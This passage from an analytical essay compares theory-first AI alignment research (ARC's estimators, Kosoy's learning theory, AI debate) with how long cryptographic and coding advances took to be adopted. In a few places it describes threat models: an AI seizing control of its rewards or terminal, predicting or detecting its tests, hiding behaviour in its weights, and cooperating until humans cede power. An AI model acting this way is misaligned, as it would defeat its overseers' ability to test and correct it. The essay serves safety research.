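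The work has had few people and little money. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an unsuccessful grant request to hire a third researcher, describes a team of two that had spent about $400,000 in the past year. Their slow progress is therefore only weak evidence that the problem is intractable. Kosoy and colleagues have proved theorems about learners in simplified settings, for example when a learner can't determine the exact probabilities, only a set of possible ones.

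### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person who could not answer it alone picks the winner. Debate adapts interactive proofs, which also gave rise to zero-knowledge proofs.

Suppose one debater gives a false total for a million numbers, and the judge has no time to add them up. The debater must also give a subtotal for each half. At least one subtotal must then be wrong, and the opponent points to it. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds the judge needs to check only one number. Irving and his colleagues proved that ideal debaters can settle a very wide class of mathematical questions this way, even when the judge can do only quick calculations.

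Most questions do not split so neatly. A dishonest debater may be able to break a false claim into so many plausible steps that even the opponent cannot find the flawed one. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published prover-estimator debate, a version that addresses this problem under further assumptions.

AISI points out two remaining gaps. The theorems describe debaters who have settled into their best strategies, so they apply only if training gets close enough to that point. The theorems also allow a small fraction of errors. At a million decisions a day, an error rate of one in 10,000 means 100 errors a day, which may be tolerable in a chatbot but not in a system that could do irreversible harm.

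| Milestone | ARC's estimators | Kosoy's theory of agents | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem stated | In part; ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", its word for such estimators | In part | 2018 |
| Theorem proved | None about safe behaviour in trained models | Some about learning; none that a practical AI is aligned | 2018, for ideal debaters; 2025, for prover-estimator debate |
| Efficient construction | Only for simple random networks | None | None that keeps the guarantee after real training |
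| Standard published | None | None | None |
| First product | None | None | None |
| Majority use | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Debate is the furthest along, probably because it could borrow definitions that complexity theorists had been refining since 1985.

### What people take from cryptography

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* borrows from computer security the habit of assuming that a design is flawed and looking for the flaw. Hutter imagined that people would train AIXI by controlling its rewards. His student Nick Hay and colleagues pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing that control. Because AIXI has an exact definition, nobody could answer that Hutter had meant something else.

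Arbital also warns against relying on complexity. The German Enigma machine had a reflector that sent each letter back through the rotors to be scrambled again. As a side effect, no letter could encrypt to itself, which greatly helped codebreakers.

Kosoy would be satisfied with the standard of evidence behind most encryption, a proof that rests on well-tested conjectures, but she adds that someone would still have to check that the assumptions hold in the finished system. *A perspective on AI safety* suggests applying this standard to current models. Researchers would state a stable observation about large models as an assumption and prove that a defence works if the assumption is true. Others would then attack the assumption. If the defence failed, they could tell whether the fault lay in the algorithm or the assumption. Katz and Lindell make the same case for security proofs.

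In online discussions, sceptics reply that people who protect computer systems seldom look for absolute guarantees. They improve security step by step, and even RSA's security depends on an unproved assumption. Theory also explains much less about deep learning than about ciphers.

Other sceptics doubt that theory usually comes first. Central banks existed for centuries before macroeconomics, and gambling is thousands of years older than probability theory. A more recent example is the blockchain Cardano. Its developers emphasised formal methods, but it did not overtake Ethereum, whose developers were less cautious. This is weak evidence, since Ethereum started first. Computing is a counterexample to the sceptics' view, because Alan Turing and others worked out its theory before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

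Turbo codes would be a better example for these sceptics, since their inventors found them largely by trial and error. But engineers can test a code by counting its errors. Testing a cipher against known attacks reveals little about how it will withstand new ones, and testing an AI system reveals little if the system can tell it is being tested. Alignment looks more like encryption in this respect, which is a reason to have a theory.

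One forum commenter who knows public-key cryptography well agrees that it shows counterintuitive ideas can succeed after a lot of effort, but finds this only mildly encouraging. Cryptographers needed decades to refine their definition of security, and attackers broke the earliest deployed public-key schemes. The commenter expects alignment to take longer because its concepts are harder to define and its experiments are harder to run. A half-finished theory could also do harm by making developers feel safe. For example, OCB2's faulty proof reassured people for 14 years.

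### Defining the target

Differential privacy is the best reply to the objection that nobody can define alignment. Dalenius had proposed an appealing privacy goal that turned out to be impossible, and 29 years passed before the inventors of differential privacy replaced it, in 2006, with a weaker guarantee that could be achieved. An alignment theorem might likewise guarantee only that a system will avoid certain catastrophes, without capturing everything people value.

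Even a modest guarantee may be hard to define formally. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* considers an AI that should obey one particular person, but nobody can write a formula that picks out a person. "Whoever is using this terminal" is easier to specify, but an AI could then take over the terminal and give itself orders. Alignment may go through many more failed definitions than encryption did, so the 29 years for differential privacy could easily be an underestimate for alignment.

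### Finding a place in existing systems

Kyber and polar codes both met existing needs. Kyber took over key exchange from elliptic curves, and 3GPP had to choose an error-correcting code for 5G anyway. Alignment theory has no comparable role to fill. That need not prevent its deployment, since public-key cryptography had no place in the browser until Netscape created one.

ARC's approach would fit current practice fairly well, since developers already train models to improve a numerical score and could add ARC's estimate to it. The main risk is overhead, which has kept homomorphic encryption out of large AI models. Kosoy's second route is harder because it would replace deep learning. It would have to compete with methods that every AI company already uses, much as a new code for 6G has to compete with polar and LDPC codes.

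### When the system is the adversary

Error-correcting codes and ciphers protect against noise and outsiders respectively, whereas a misaligned AI could work against the people training it. Interactive proofs come closest to this situation, because their soundness has to hold however clever the prover is. They achieve this by making the prover defend an exact statement, and alignment researchers often don't have one.

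In the 2025 attack on Polyhedra's proof system, a program predicted which of its steps the verifier would check. A capable AI might similarly predict how its developers will test it. Polyhedra could fix the flaw by limiting program complexity, but nobody can require an advanced AI to be simpler than its overseers.

Cryptography also suggests a limit to what inspection can find. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that studying its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If someone hid a dangerous behaviour in a neural network this way, examining the finished weights would not reveal it. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training, before anything can be hidden. None of the earlier cases required engineers to monitor how an attacker developed, so the lags are weak evidence about how long this part would take.

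### Learning from failures

Cryptographers learned a great deal from broken schemes, but alignment researchers may not be able to do the same. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that even 300 years of theorising would probably produce the wrong answer if researchers couldn't test it on AI far more intelligent than people. Astronomers, for example, agreed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. The page also predicts that a failed test would leave no survivors to learn from it.

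In cryptography, some failures can be found before they do harm. Researchers broke 33 of NIST's 69 candidates, and even the two that failed very late, Rainbow and SIKE, were broken before people depended on them. But those attackers had an exact specification and could prove success by producing a secret key, whereas a model that deceives its testers leaves no such proof. In *AI alignment metastrategy*, Kosoy imagines AI systems that cooperate because people still have power over them, and stop cooperating once people have handed them enough of the economy.

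Critics of theory-first work expect each generation of AI to be only slightly more capable than the last, which would give developers many chances to correct mistakes. *The hard core of alignment* argues, however, that a sufficiently capable system could interfere with the correction. The disagreement is partly about whether failures in weaker systems will resemble those in stronger ones. If they do, alignment could progress much as cryptography did, with researchers attacking systems and repairing the flaws they find.

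### Comparing the lags with AI forecasts

Forecasts in November 2026 differed widely:

- Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who founded ARC, saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.
- Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.
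- Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The 20-year example gives a rough comparison. The table assumes that someone proves a suitable theorem at the end of 2026 or 2031.

| Lag from theorem to majority use | Proved in 2026 | Proved in 2031 |
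|---|---|---|
| 20 years, with no help from AI | 2046 | 2051 |
| 12.8 years, if AI speeds up research and coding tenfold | 2039 | 2044 |
| 6.8 years, if AI also halves the time for everything else | 2033 | 2038 |

All six dates fall after Patel's forecast, but three fall before Erdil's median, so people who share Erdil's view have much more reason to fund theory than people who share Patel's. The 2026 column is also optimistic, since none of the three programmes had such a theorem in early December.

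Majority use may be the wrong endpoint for AI, though. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and one of them could adopt a method without persuading millions of website owners. Firefox, for example, began using HACL\* within weeks of the paper on it. However, a single developer that skips the safeguard might be enough for an AI catastrophe, whereas 90% adoption protects most users of a browser.

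More researchers would help only if they can work in parallel. *A note about differential technological development* treats serial time, the years needed for steps that must follow one another, as a critical resource. Kosoy disagrees about her own programme, which she says has many problems that people could work on at the same time. ARC's researcher says academics could also divide up the work on estimators by taking different kinds of network, but that the work on real inputs still requires too much background to hand over. So the most neglected items on ARC's list are also those that extra money would speed up least at first.

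### Choosing research with a deadline

People who doubt that a full theory will arrive in time can fund work closer to deployment. *The Plan* predicts that the gap between theory and practice will be very hard to cross only the first few times, and compares it to the field-effect transistor, after which other solid-state devices came more easily. Zero-knowledge proofs followed that pattern, taking 28 years to reach the first efficient general system and three more to reach Zcash. For alignment, this favours testing an incomplete ARC estimator on a small trained model before extending the theory further. But Kosoy points out that a new AI design could make methods tuned to the old one useless.

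Another response is to leave the theory unfinished and let AI systems complete it. This suits ARC's estimators much better than the scoring function, because a computer can compare an estimate on a small network with the exact answer, but no automatic test can show whether the scoring function captures what people want. If AI systems will soon write most of the proofs, human theorists should probably spend more of their time on definitions.

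Christiano calls for a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment catch up. Kosoy would stop as much capabilities research as possible, develop the theory until researchers can propose an alignment method with high confidence, and only then begin cautious experiments. She thinks the main risk of this plan is that someone else builds dangerous AI first. She later supported a global moratorium that would bind her own group too. Without one, she would not wait for academic consensus before building on the theory, but she would first want the theory to be far more developed and tested on scaled-down models.

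Opponents of a pause argue that it would push research into less careful countries and deny alignment researchers the stronger models they need for testing. NIST's competition gives some support for delay, since researchers broke Rainbow and SIKE only after more than four years. But those years helped because people kept attacking the schemes. A pause in which nobody could test alignment ideas would be much less useful, and the opponents share this view with the position on Yudkowsky and Soares's site.

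The same critics say theory-first alignment has already had its chance. Before 2020, researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and relied heavily on theory and toy experiments, which the critics think taught them little about the systems that followed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered this work, later turned to public outreach. Kosoy told Petillo that MIRI made this change because it believed there was too little time to develop the theory, which is different from concluding that the theory was impossible. She also argues that experiments alone cannot reveal a sudden change beyond the range of the data.

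The critics are right that the older theory did not produce a method that AI companies could use. The work could still succeed eventually, because in 1990 both LDPC codes and knapsack encryption looked like failures, although only knapsack encryption had actually failed. Gallager's simulations had already shown in the early 1960s that LDPC codes worked well at small sizes, which set them apart from knapsack encryption. A funder could ask theory-first programmes for similar evidence, such as an estimator that finds a rare, deliberately planted failure in a small trained network when sampling misses it. ARC's researcher sets a comparable test for the work on structure, saying that good toy examples would be "a huge win" and continued failure to find them "a huge red flag".
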